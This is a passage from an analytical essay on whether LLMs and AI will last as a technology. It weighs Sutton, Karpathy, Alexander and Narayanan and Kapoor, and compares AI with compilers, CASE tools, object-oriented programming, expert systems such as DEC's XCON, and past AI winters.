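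The chess example doesn't fully support Karpathy, though. As Sutton notes, learning played little part in the 1997 program. It was mostly ordinary human-written code, and it won because it searched so much. The bitter lesson therefore favors software that can use a lot of computing, and learning is only one of the two ways Sutton gives to do that.

The bitter lesson also implies that if another method turns extra computing into ability more efficiently than LLMs do, it will overtake them. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton suggested that LLMs might become an example of the lesson, because they depend on human writing and systems that learn from experience could surpass them.

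I think the essay is good evidence that some computing-heavy form of learning will remain central to AI. But Sutton chose his own examples, and in all of them it is fairly easy to tell whether the program succeeded, such as by winning a game or recognizing a word. Success is harder to judge for much of what people want from software, and much of the rest is so easy to specify that it doesn't require machine learning.

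### Where written code has stayed

Trencseni objected that networks have not replaced ordinary code in general. The Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and big-budget video games all still run on logic that people wrote. Even for predictions, Trencseni's team mostly uses older statistical methods such as random forests (which average the answers of many simple decision trees), because most companies don't have enough data to train their own large network.

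A payroll program shows why written code survives. It works out tax from rules a government has already written down. A network trained on past payslips would at best reproduce those rules, and if it were right 99.9% of the time, it would still get one payslip in 1,000 wrong. An engineer in the online discussion that Trencseni summarizes argued that networks spread only where nobody can write an exact specification and data is plentiful. This is close to Karpathy's own rule, and most business software doesn't meet the first condition because it can be specified exactly.

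The ordinary code around a learned model can be very large. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of systems that recommend social media posts. Increasingly general learned models choose the posts, but the business rules, interface and other components can still come to around a million lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the bitter lesson is a valuable observation about AI methods but has never been close to true of AI products.

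Databases are a fair test of whether neural networks will spread beyond AI, because Karpathy offered them in 2017 as an early sign that this was happening. A database needs an index to find records quickly, and the standard kind is a branching structure called a B-tree. Researchers had trained a network to predict where each record was stored, and it was up to 70% faster than a B-tree and used about a tenth of the memory. Yet widely used databases such as PostgreSQL still use B-trees by default. An index has to stay correct as people add and delete records, and B-trees already do this well enough that few companies have a reason to switch.

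So Karpathy was right about vision, speech, translation and games, and mostly premature about everything else.

### How much code AI writes

AI has changed ordinary software more by writing it than by replacing it. Trencseni calls this "Software 1.5". Google said in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that by April 2026 Snap's chief executive was putting the share of its new code at 65%.

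When an LLM writes a payroll program, it produces ordinary code that can run for years without calling an LLM. In Karpathy's terms, people are using Software 3.0 to produce more Software 1.0, so these percentages don't show that learned software is displacing written software.

It makes sense to have an LLM write the payroll program instead of calculating each payslip, because the finished program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and can be inspected by a person. In the long run, this could weaken Karpathy's prediction, since making code easier to produce makes it practical to write rules for jobs that used to be too fiddly. It could also strengthen his prediction if people get used to asking an LLM directly and stop needing separate programs for small tasks.

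More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If all that code went into releases, each one contained about six times as much code as before. Some releases may have been more ambitious, but in the study's analysis of mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before.

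Knowing how developers spend their time helps reconcile the two numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier research that put the share spent on coding at anywhere from 9% to 61%. If coding takes a share s of the working day and AI reduces that time to zero, a developer can finish at most 1/(1 − s) times as much work. That is 1.1 times as much if coding takes 9% of the day, and about 2.6 times if it takes 61%. If coding took 23% of the day and AI eliminated all of it, you would expect a gain of 30%.

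Narayanan and Kapoor divide software development into deciding what to build, writing it, and then testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly shortened the writing. Developers also have to spend time supervising the agent. In SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes. Agent code that people accepted without much review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers chose to share their sessions, so these rates may not be typical.

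None of this gives developers much reason to stop using AI. A tool that increases releases by 30% is well worth keeping, even if that gain is far smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

### Changing methods without a pause

In May 2026, Alexander addressed people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it must therefore be far away. He granted the first two claims for the sake of argument and attacked the third. His essay in Astral Codex Ten is about when AGI will arrive, but if he is right, AI could also lose its leading method without much interruption. The argument has four premises:

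1. AGI and LLMs will share a recent common ancestor. Alexander arranges the discoveries behind LLMs as a family tree, which runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning and the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. In that case the field only has to go back to about 2017 and take a different branch.
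2. A discovery as big as the transformer could come fairly soon. Alexander bases this on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted already.
3. AI companies will turn to a new method when the old one stops paying. While more computing still makes LLMs better, a leading company has little reason to risk a switch. If that ends, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have.
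4. The companies already have the computing power to scale up whatever works. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but by his account most of that time went into scaling up. A method that someone discovers in 2030 could go straight into data centers that already exist.

Alexander concludes that people should forecast AI by extending the current trend, even if they think LLMs will fail. He expects whatever replaces LLMs to start where they stop and continue at about the same rate.

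The first premise seems mostly right, although the comparison with the brain is loose, because nobody has shown that brains learn by backpropagation. But closely related methods can still arrive decades apart. The multilayer network and modern deep learning are next to each other on Alexander's own list, which dates them to 1967 and 2010. He could reply that those 43 years were partly a wait for faster chips and more data, which AI companies now have.

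The fourth premise therefore matters, and it holds better for some successors than for others. Karpathy pointed out in 2017 that a typical network needs little more than two operations, multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative results with zero, which makes it easy to build specialized chips for. Data centers are now full of such chips, so a successor that relies on the same operations would have a large head start, while one that needs quite different ones might have to wait for new hardware.

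It might also have to wait for data. The Knight Institute essay compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but took more than two decades. A car has to practice on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. If Sutton is right that AI must learn from its own experience, computing power may be easier to get than that experience. LeCun's approach would be less affected, because Meta's world model learned mostly from internet video.

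### Whether a successor will be ready

Alexander's weakest premise is that a successor will be available when companies need one. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus each have a candidate, but Alexander also expects companies to avoid risking money on alternatives while LLMs keep improving. The better LLMs do, the less anyone will know about how the alternatives work at full scale.

Small tests can show researchers that a method is promising. The transformer's designers needed only eight chips to see that theirs was, but their early translation test could not have shown them that transformers would one day write software. If an alternative to the transformer becomes impressive only at large scale, a company will have to build it at that scale before knowing whether it works, and may try several that don't.

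Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about whether the field will find new methods. They argue that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones, as they did with neural networks for decades. The number of machine learning papers has been doubling in less than two years, but this growth doesn't necessarily help. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. Researchers who can't keep up with new papers tend to rely on well-known ones.

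Alexander anticipated part of this objection. He agrees that discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but says that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search. Chu and Evans's result weakens the claim about researchers, because it suggests that adding people can slow the turnover of ideas. It is weaker evidence about companies, because citations measure attention, and a company with stalled models and a huge data center would have a strong incentive to try an idea that nobody cites.

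The recent turn from pretraining to reinforcement learning is the best precedent for Alexander's argument, since it followed almost exactly the sequence he describes. However, the new models were still transformers that had first learned to predict text, so the companies could keep nearly everything they had built. Replacing the LLM with a world model would be a much bigger change.

A delay of only a few months therefore seems plausible if the fix leaves most of the LLM in place, but a delay of several years wouldn't be surprising if the field needs a different kind of model. Alexander also assumes that companies could keep paying for their data centers while they searched for a solution, which is reasonable for a few months but doubtful for several years.

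### AI as ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on rapid progress, so even a gap of several years would matter little to it. By "normal" technology they mean technology in the same class as electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people remaining in control of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI isn't going away and won't become a niche that most people can ignore, as cryptocurrency did. They say their view covers every method people call AI, and similar technologies that go by other names, so it would still hold if transformers, LLMs or deep learning fell out of use.

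They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products. Individuals learn when the products are useful and when to distrust them. Finally, organizations change their procedures, and sometimes governments change the law. A breakthrough speeds up the first step but may barely speed up the others.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who switched to electricity didn't save much. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they organized, hired and trained workers.

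This history suggests a strong reason to expect AI to last. A factory owner who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor could have switched back, but doing so after rebuilding the factory would have been very expensive. If AI follows the same course, it will become harder to remove as organizations rearrange their work around it, even if the models stop improving.

By that standard, AI was not yet deeply embedded in 2025. About 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot account, and the figures don't show how many hours people spent using either. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

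Software engineering is a better test, because AI is very capable at it and few regulations restrict its use. The early results fit their view. Federal Reserve economists estimated that the number of software engineers in the US was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York requires companies that announce mass layoffs to say whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Companies may have underreported automation's role, and even a gradual effect can become large. If the 3-point gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer software engineers than without AI.

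The Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to approach AGI gradually over the next few decades and to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The objection seems fair, but it concerns the label and gives no reason to think AI will fade.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, is a more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds unless there is some such break with the past. He doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the exception is a large one, and METR's evidence that AI progress has sped up makes it harder to set aside. If AI does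 begin to improve itself in this way, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about the pace of change, but AI will hardly have been a passing stage.

People remember electricity because it lasted, so anyone who uses it as the model for AI already assumes part of what they are trying to prove. Comparing AI with the airship would lead to a different conclusion.

### When AI works, people rename it

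Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to include technologies that people don't call AI. Researchers have long complained that people stop calling a technique AI once it works, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Route planning is a good example. In 1968, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a search method that grew out of their work on a robot named Shakey. It finds the shortest path by first exploring the routes with the lowest total of distance already covered and estimated distance left. Navigation software uses A* and related methods, but hardly anyone thinks of a driving route as AI. Reading the handwriting on a check was also once an AI research problem, and is now an ordinary feature of banking apps. Software still uses the rules of expert systems,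 now called "business logic".

The AI effect can make AI look much less durable than it is. Suppose researchers develop ten techniques, and five work so well that they become ordinary features of other products. If people stop counting those five as AI, only failures and unfinished projects remain, and anyone who judged the field by them would conclude that AI never lasts.

In the 2020s, by contrast, companies have often had a reason to keep calling working technology AI, because the label currently attracts customers and investors. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its survey counted the transcription of dictated notes, a fairly mature technology that might have lost the name in an earlier decade. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because this was received better than saying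 money was tight. Companies could quickly drop the label if it became an embarrassment.

The AI effect can also become an excuse. If all useful software that came partly from AI research counts as a success for AI, no evidence could show that AI had been temporary. A stricter test is whether the technique still does the job and the product would be noticeably worse without it. A* and the neural network that reads checks pass this test, but a chatbot that a company added to its website in 2024 to please investors might not.

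### How the predictions differ

All three views could survive LeCun's being right about LLMs, but they make different predictions about what happens next.

If learned software is displacing written software, programmers should be deleting code, as they did at Tesla. Networks should also be moving into databases, operating systems and accounting programs, where written code already works. So far AI has mostly increased the amount of ordinary code. If that is still true in the 2030s, Karpathy's rule will have described an important class of problems but not the future of software as a whole. The arguments of Alexander and of Narayanan and Kapoor do not depend on networks taking over programs that already work with written code.

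Alexander expects that if LLMs stop improving, capabilities will level off for a few months and then resume their earlier growth with a different method. Five years without much progress, at companies that still had money and computing power, would be strong evidence against him. It would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think organizations will need decades to absorb even existing AI.

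Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the long delay between advances in AI and their effects on the economy will persist even if capabilities leap ahead. A major industry reorganizing itself around AI within two or three years of a breakthrough would count strongly against this prediction. They also make a narrower prediction that people can check sooner, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

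## Which earlier software revolutions lasted and which faded

Earlier inventions that people expected to change how they made software are a fairer precedent for AI than electricity. Everyone knows electricity lasted, while some of these inventions failed. Compilers and relational databases lasted, and are now so ordinary that few people think of them as inventions. The market for expert systems boomed in the mid-1980s but was very small ten years later.

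### Compilers

Before 1954, programmers wrote nearly all programs in machine language or in assembly language, which replaces the numbers of machine language with short names. Either way, they had to spell out every small step for one model of computer. A compiler lets programmers write something closer to a mathematical formula and translates it into those steps. In the 1950s people called this "automatic programming".

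Promoters oversold the "automatic programming" systems of the early 1950s. John Backus (1981), who led the development of IBM's FORTRAN compiler, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that some promoters claimed their systems had almost human abilities to understand what users needed. The systems actually did clerical work, and they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten.

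This loss of speed mattered because of how computer centers spent their money. Programmers typically cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up to half of the machine's time. So out of every $100, a center might spend about $50 on programmers, $25 on debugging and $25 on running finished programs. A tool that cut the first two costs to a quarter would save about $56, but if the finished programs ran ten times slower, running them would cost $250 instead of $25.

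Backus therefore had his team focus on making the translated programs nearly as fast as handwritten ones. IBM released FORTRAN in April 1957. About a year and a half later, Backus (1958) estimated in *Automatic Programming* that it produced more than half of the new instructions at some sixty sites with an IBM 704 computer, and that it had cut the cost of programming and debugging by about four to one. These were the developer's own figures, but they describe a fast change in a profession that had resisted it. Backus (1976) wrote that many programmers of the time saw themselves as a priesthood guarding its mysteries, and some had even opposed the use of decimal numbers. The second version of FORTRAN also let programs call routines written by hand, so sites could keep using their existing code.

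Compilers made programming much cheaper but didn't eliminate the need for programmers. Zepcevski argues in a University of Minnesota dissertation that FORTRAN and the business language COBOL let more people program and attempt more elaborate systems, which made software more complex again.

Most of the individual products disappeared. The Shape of Code's *Evidence for 28 possible compilers in 1957* (2017) reproduces a list of more than 110 "automatic coding systems" from that year. FORTRAN is the only system of its generation still in wide use. But the few languages that survive can last for decades. FORTRAN and COBOL, which dates from 1959, both got new international standards in 2023, largely because organizations own decades of working programs written in them. Anyone who looked only at the surviving languages would therefore greatly overestimate how long a typical language lasts.

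### Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools

In the 1980s, vendors promised to repeat the compiler's success at a higher level of abstraction. With a fourth-generation language, a manager would describe a result, such as last quarter's sales by region, and the software would work out the steps. Developers drew diagrams of a system in computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which checked the diagrams for consistency and generated some of the code. A popular book of the time, by the consultant James Martin, was titled *Application Development Without Programmers*.

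Many companies bought these products, but good figures on how much they used them are hard to find. Managers did do many small jobs without a programmer, but mostly with other tools. Frederick Brooks (1986), who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, noted in *No Silver Bullet* that people routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for work that would once have required a custom COBOL program.

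Brooks was skeptical of diagrams because a program has several overlapping structures, such as the order of its steps and the flow of its data, and no single drawing shows them all. He also observed that programmers usually drew their flowcharts after writing the program. CASE tools mostly faded as separate products in the 1990s, but programmers adopted parts of them in their ordinary tools. Code editors now check for errors as people type, and shared databases track every change a team makes. SQL, which people use to query relational databases, is the best-known fourth-generation language still in use.

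### Object-oriented programming

An object combines data with the operations that may change it. A bank account object might hold a balance that the rest of the program can change only through the object's deposit and withdrawal operations. Programmers can then define a savings account as an account with interest added, without writing the account code again. The idea goes back to Simula 67, a programming language from the 1960s. By the 1980s, its supporters hoped that companies would assemble new software largely from objects they already had.

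Brooks shared some of this hope in 1986. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, a chapter he added to the 1995 edition of his book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he explained why the method had spread so slowly. He wrote that programmers first have to learn to think in a new way, while the largest benefits come later, when they extend or maintain the software. James Coggins, a columnist on the language C++, told him that the method would not speed up the first or second project but would speed up the fifth.

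Reuse was harder than people had hoped. The consultant Ed Yourdon estimated that a reusable component takes twice as much work as one written for a single program, and Brooks thought three times was closer. By Brooks's figure, a company has to use a component three times to break even, not counting the time programmers spend finding it and learning how it works.

Object-oriented programming lasted despite its slow adoption. In 1995, 28 years after the early object-oriented language Simula 67, a careful observer could have called the method a disappointment and been wrong about its future. C++ was already replacing the older language C in many places, and Java, C# and Python, which all provide objects, later became some of the most widely used languages. Slow adoption of AI would be similarly weak evidence that it is fading.

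### Expert systems and relational databases

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh compares relational databases with expert systems, which started out very similarly. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and startups with close ties to universities sold the technologies as platforms for companies to build their own applications on. Both ideas won their inventors Turing Awards, the highest honor in computer science.

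A relational database stores information in tables, such as one for customers and another for orders. Older databases made a program follow links from one record to the next, so a change in how the database stored its records could break the program. With a relational database, a user can ask for all customers in Chicago with unpaid orders, and the software decides how to find them. As with compilers, skeptics doubted that software could choose an efficient method as well as a programmer could. IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial work showing that it could.

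To build an expert system, specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert and wrote down the expert's decisions as if-then rules. They loaded the rules into a program called an inference engine, ran it on test cases, traced each mistake back to a rule and asked the expert what was wrong with it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a highly skilled professional. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system startup, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week.

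Oracle and other database companies made their products the standard place for businesses to keep their data, but the market for expert systems collapsed at about the same time as government funding for AI fell. Haigh argues that the market collapsed because most companies couldn't develop the skills to use the software well. They had bought systems to automate expertise but had to hire new experts to maintain them.

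This seems right, and the division of labor helps explain it. A database company writes the difficult part once for all its customers, and each customer's clerks fill the tables as part of their normal work. An expert system company could also write the inference engine once, but each customer then had to write its own rules. That was the difficult part, and it never ended because the facts behind the rules kept changing.

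### XCON at DEC

XCON is the best example of this because it worked. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers from a list of hundreds, and orders often left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together. DEC had tried to automate the checking several times without success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for the job, which McDermott (1980) described in *R1*, its original name. It handled an order like this:

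1. It looked up each component on the order in a database of 420 parts.
2. It searched its rules for those whose conditions matched the configuration so far. One rule applied if a certain type of disk drive had no controller and two suitable controllers were free.
3. It carried out a matching rule, in this case by connecting the drive to both controllers. This changed the configuration, so other rules now matched.
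4. It repeated this about a thousand times, adding missing parts along the way, and then drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

In late 1979 a team of six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its rules. After McDermott corrected them, the system configured all 50 orders correctly. When it was first released, XCON had 480 rules about configuration and another 292 that were more general, though accounts often give the total as 480.

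DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. A Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon*, reports that XCON saved $25 million and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy.

XCON was hard to maintain. DEC first assigned maintenance to engineers who were not AI specialists and didn't know the language XCON was written in, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By then XCON had grown to 2,500 rules, and DEC was training maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

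*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that DEC's expert system XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

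Even so, XCON was probably worth the money. In 1986 Brooks put the cost of a year of a programmer's work at about $100,000. At that rate, 59 people would have cost around $6 million a year, far less than even the lower estimate of the savings. But the savings depended on how many computers DEC sold, and the rules had to be updated whenever the products changed, regardless of sales. A company with equally complicated products and a tenth of the sales might have saved $4 million and still spent $6 million on upkeep, so the most famous success of expert systems was a poor guide to what most buyers could expect.

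The job XCON did has lasted longer than its method. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later system for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed about as fast as DEC's. It used structured descriptions of each product in place of XCON's large collection of if-then rules. The software could check these descriptions for contradictions, and product experts could understand them with a little help. Preparing a factory order by hand had taken 7 to 14 days, and the new system could do it at the push of a button.

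### "No Silver Bullet"

Brooks's 1986 paper gave a general reason to doubt that any single invention would transform programming. He divided the difficulty of making software into essential and accidental difficulty. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what the software should do and how its parts fit together. The accidental difficulty is expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a computer. "Accidental" here is Aristotle's term for something that isn't part of a thing's nature.

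A better programming language can make a payroll program shorter, but someone still has to decide what happens when an employee moves to another state mid-month. Brooks thought this kind of work would always be hard, because software is complex, has to conform to arbitrary human rules, keeps changing and is difficult to picture.

Eliminating accidental difficulty saves at most the time spent on it, so doing so can raise productivity tenfold only if that difficulty takes up at least 90% of the work. High-level languages such as FORTRAN had improved productivity at least fivefold, by most estimates, which suggests that accidental difficulty once took up 80% of the work or more. Brooks believed that the share was now much smaller. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He thought object-oriented programming,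 expert systems and better tools would each bring smaller gains, and he expected nothing from graphical programming.

In 1995 Brooks judged that his prediction of no tenfold gain from a single invention was holding up. He now put accidental difficulty at half of the work or less, so removing it could at most double productivity. Yourdon had seen fivefold gains from workstations and software tools, but nobody had shown Brooks a tenfold gain from a single invention. Brooks had also expected all the innovations of the time to bring a tenfold gain together, and he admitted this looked too optimistic.

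Brooks was judging his own prediction, and software productivity is hard to measure. His definition of a silver bullet also helped him, because it excluded buying software, which he treated as a way to avoid building it. Yet a company that buys a payroll package for a few thousand dollars instead of writing its own can easily save more than nine-tenths of the work, and Brooks himself called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in software. David Harel, another computer scientist, objected that ten years was too short to expect much improvement. Brooks replied, fairly, that the people selling these methods had promised quick results.

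Brooks's prediction expired in 1996, so LLMs can't refute it, but they seriously challenge the argument behind it. He found it hard even to imagine how a program could write ordinary software from a description of the problem. LLM agents now do this. They also do some of the essential work, since an agent that builds a booking system has to decide what happens when two people want the same room.

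Brooks said he would believe in a silver bullet when an independent user reported a tenfold improvement. The GitHub study's 30% increase in releases is far smaller. Brooks may also have identified part of the reason when he argued that customers don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it. LLMs make early versions very easy to produce, which should help, but people still have to try them and decide what they want.

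### How LLMs compare

The technologies that lasted seem to differ from those that faded in four ways: how much they cost to maintain, how much they relied on scarce skills, how well they fit existing systems and how much they gained from faster hardware.

LLMs look more like databases than expert systems in how they are maintained. The developer trains one model for all its customers, and a company whose products change can give the model a new catalog instead of rewriting 3,000 rules. But individual mistakes are harder to fix. When XCON made an error, McDermott could find the faulty rule and change it, but nobody can reliably do that with knowledge spread across billions of weights. Companies also have to retest their prompts when a developer replaces a model, and maintain the extra code that models write for them.

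LLMs differ most from expert systems in the skills they require. The people who maintained DEC's expert system, XCON, trained for about a year, while anyone who can write a clear request can start using an LLM the same day. Checking the LLM's answer still takes expertise, though. DEC had experts who could spend an hour or two on each of XCON's test orders, but a company that uses an LLM because it has no experts can't check its output that way.

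LLMs also fit well with existing software. Some expert systems ran on expensive workstations designed for the AI language Lisp, whereas an LLM can work with a company's current databases and write code in the languages its programmers already use. LLMs compare less favorably with compilers. David Parnas, whom Brooks quotes, called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had. English could be the next such language. Programmers could stop reading machine code because a compiler translates an exact program and almost never changes its meaning, but an LLM has to guess what an ambiguous request means, so its users still need to read or test what it writes.

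Faster hardware did little for XCON, which needed only about two and a half minutes of computing per order in 1979, because the bottleneck was the people who wrote its rules. Compilers gained a great deal, because cheaper machines made programmers' time a larger share of the cost. LLMs probably gain more from faster hardware than any earlier technology did. But new hardware can also make a tool unnecessary. Many early automatic programming systems existed mainly to handle floating-point arithmetic, and they lost their purpose when the IBM 704 could do it directly.

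These conditions come from only a few cases whose outcomes are known, so they are more of a hypothesis than a tested rule. LLMs also differ from expert systems in ways the conditions don't cover. Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, describe twentieth-century AI as mostly academic, government-funded and rarely used outside the laboratory, and today's AI as mostly commercial, investor-funded and widely used. LLMs have therefore reached far more people than expert systems did, but they depend more on investors. DEC could run XCON for as long as it paid its own staff, whereas most LLM customers rent a model from a company that has to keep paying for data centers, unless they use one they can download. But an LLM can help with its own upkeep by testing and repairing the software around it, which XCON couldn't do.

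LLMs are also easier to replace than old programming languages, and one of the main reasons those languages survived is that they were hard to replace. A bank with ten million lines of COBOL can't easily switch to another language, but a company with a thousand English prompts can try them on a rival system without rewriting them all. Engineers have replaced the insides of compilers and databases many times while people went on using FORTRAN and SQL. They could likewise replace LLMs with another kind of model that takes instructions in English. The history of software therefore gives more reason to expect people to keep instructing computers in ordinary language than to expect LLMs to keep carrying out those instructions.

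## AI winters and whether one is beginning

The collapse of the expert systems market in the late 1980s was part of an AI winter, a slump in funding and interest that lasted for years. Accounts differ on whether there have been one or two such winters. AI share prices dropped sharply in the autumn of 2026, so many people are asking whether another is beginning.

### One winter or two

The usual account has two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Both followed extravagant promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do every job people did in organizations. Machines were still far from this in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. British funding supposedly collapsed, American funders started asking harder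 questions, and the field struggled until expert systems revived it.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. He explains that the council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify cutting off funding to one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. It isn't clear how an attack on Michie would have caused an international collapse. American funding did become harder to get, but partly for an unrelated reason. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work with no direct military use. The agency, now called DARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

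Meanwhile, interest in AI was growing. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its worst. By then, one in eleven of the society's members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

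Joining a group costs little, so these figures are weak evidence about funding. Some of AI's growth must also have come from the growth of computer science, in which American students earned 15,121 bachelor's degrees in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier. But the two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because the cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and the people who worked there later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. If a winter requires a fall in interest as well as funding, the 1970s were not a winter.

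Haigh also thinks the second winter lasted longer than is usually thought. In *Communications of the ACM*, he describes a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Barbara Grosz led the American AI researchers' association from 1993 to 1995, when the winter is usually said to have ended. In *Whither AI* (2005), she recalled "continuing concern" about a winter in those years.

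Haigh's other evidence is that no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. This is weaker than it looks, because none won between 1976 and 1993 either, and those years include the whole expert systems boom. The prize also tends to come long after the work. Judea Pearl won in 2011, largely for research from the 1980s, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio won in 2018, partly for work they did during the winter.

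Word counts have a different problem, since many researchers in the 1990s avoided the label "AI". The slump also didn't reach South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The evidence best supports a single winter, mostly in the US and Britain, in which the name "AI" stayed out of favor longer than the research did.

### How the boom of the 1980s ended

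The boom owed a lot to government money and fear of Japan. In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that could reason with logic and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford warned that the US would lose computing to Japan as it had lost television manufacturing. Britain and the European Community set up their own programs. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military machines that could see, understand speech and drive themselves.

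Private money poured in as well. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The collapse then came in stages:

1. The hardware makers failed first. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold the specialized Lisp workstations that some expert systems ran on. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers at much lower prices, and the specialists couldn't keep up. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.
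2. DARPA gave up on its flagship. The Strategic Computing Initiative assumed that existing AI methods would be good enough once computers got faster. Speech recognition went well but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA dropped the autonomous land vehicle, its main test of whether the parts worked together. The agency's leaders quietly moved on to high-performance numerical computing.
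3. Business customers left as they found out how many specialists it took to maintain an expert system.
4. Japan's project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but few people outside the project wanted them.

Some of this happened for reasons other than AI failing. The Lisp machine makers lost to cheaper computers that could run the same kinds of programs, and IntelliCorp, an expert system company, converted its software to run on PCs.

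DARPA's change of direction also did less harm than it seemed to at the time. DARPA had funded early work at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, where a small neural network was steering a van by 1989. In 1995 a Navlab car steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States. Neural networks also turned out to need fast numerical computing, which DARPA had chosen over symbolic AI.

### The "Dark Ages of AI" panel

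In August 1984, while AI was still attracting heavy investment, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on what could go wrong. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*, and people often cite it as a prediction of the AI winter.

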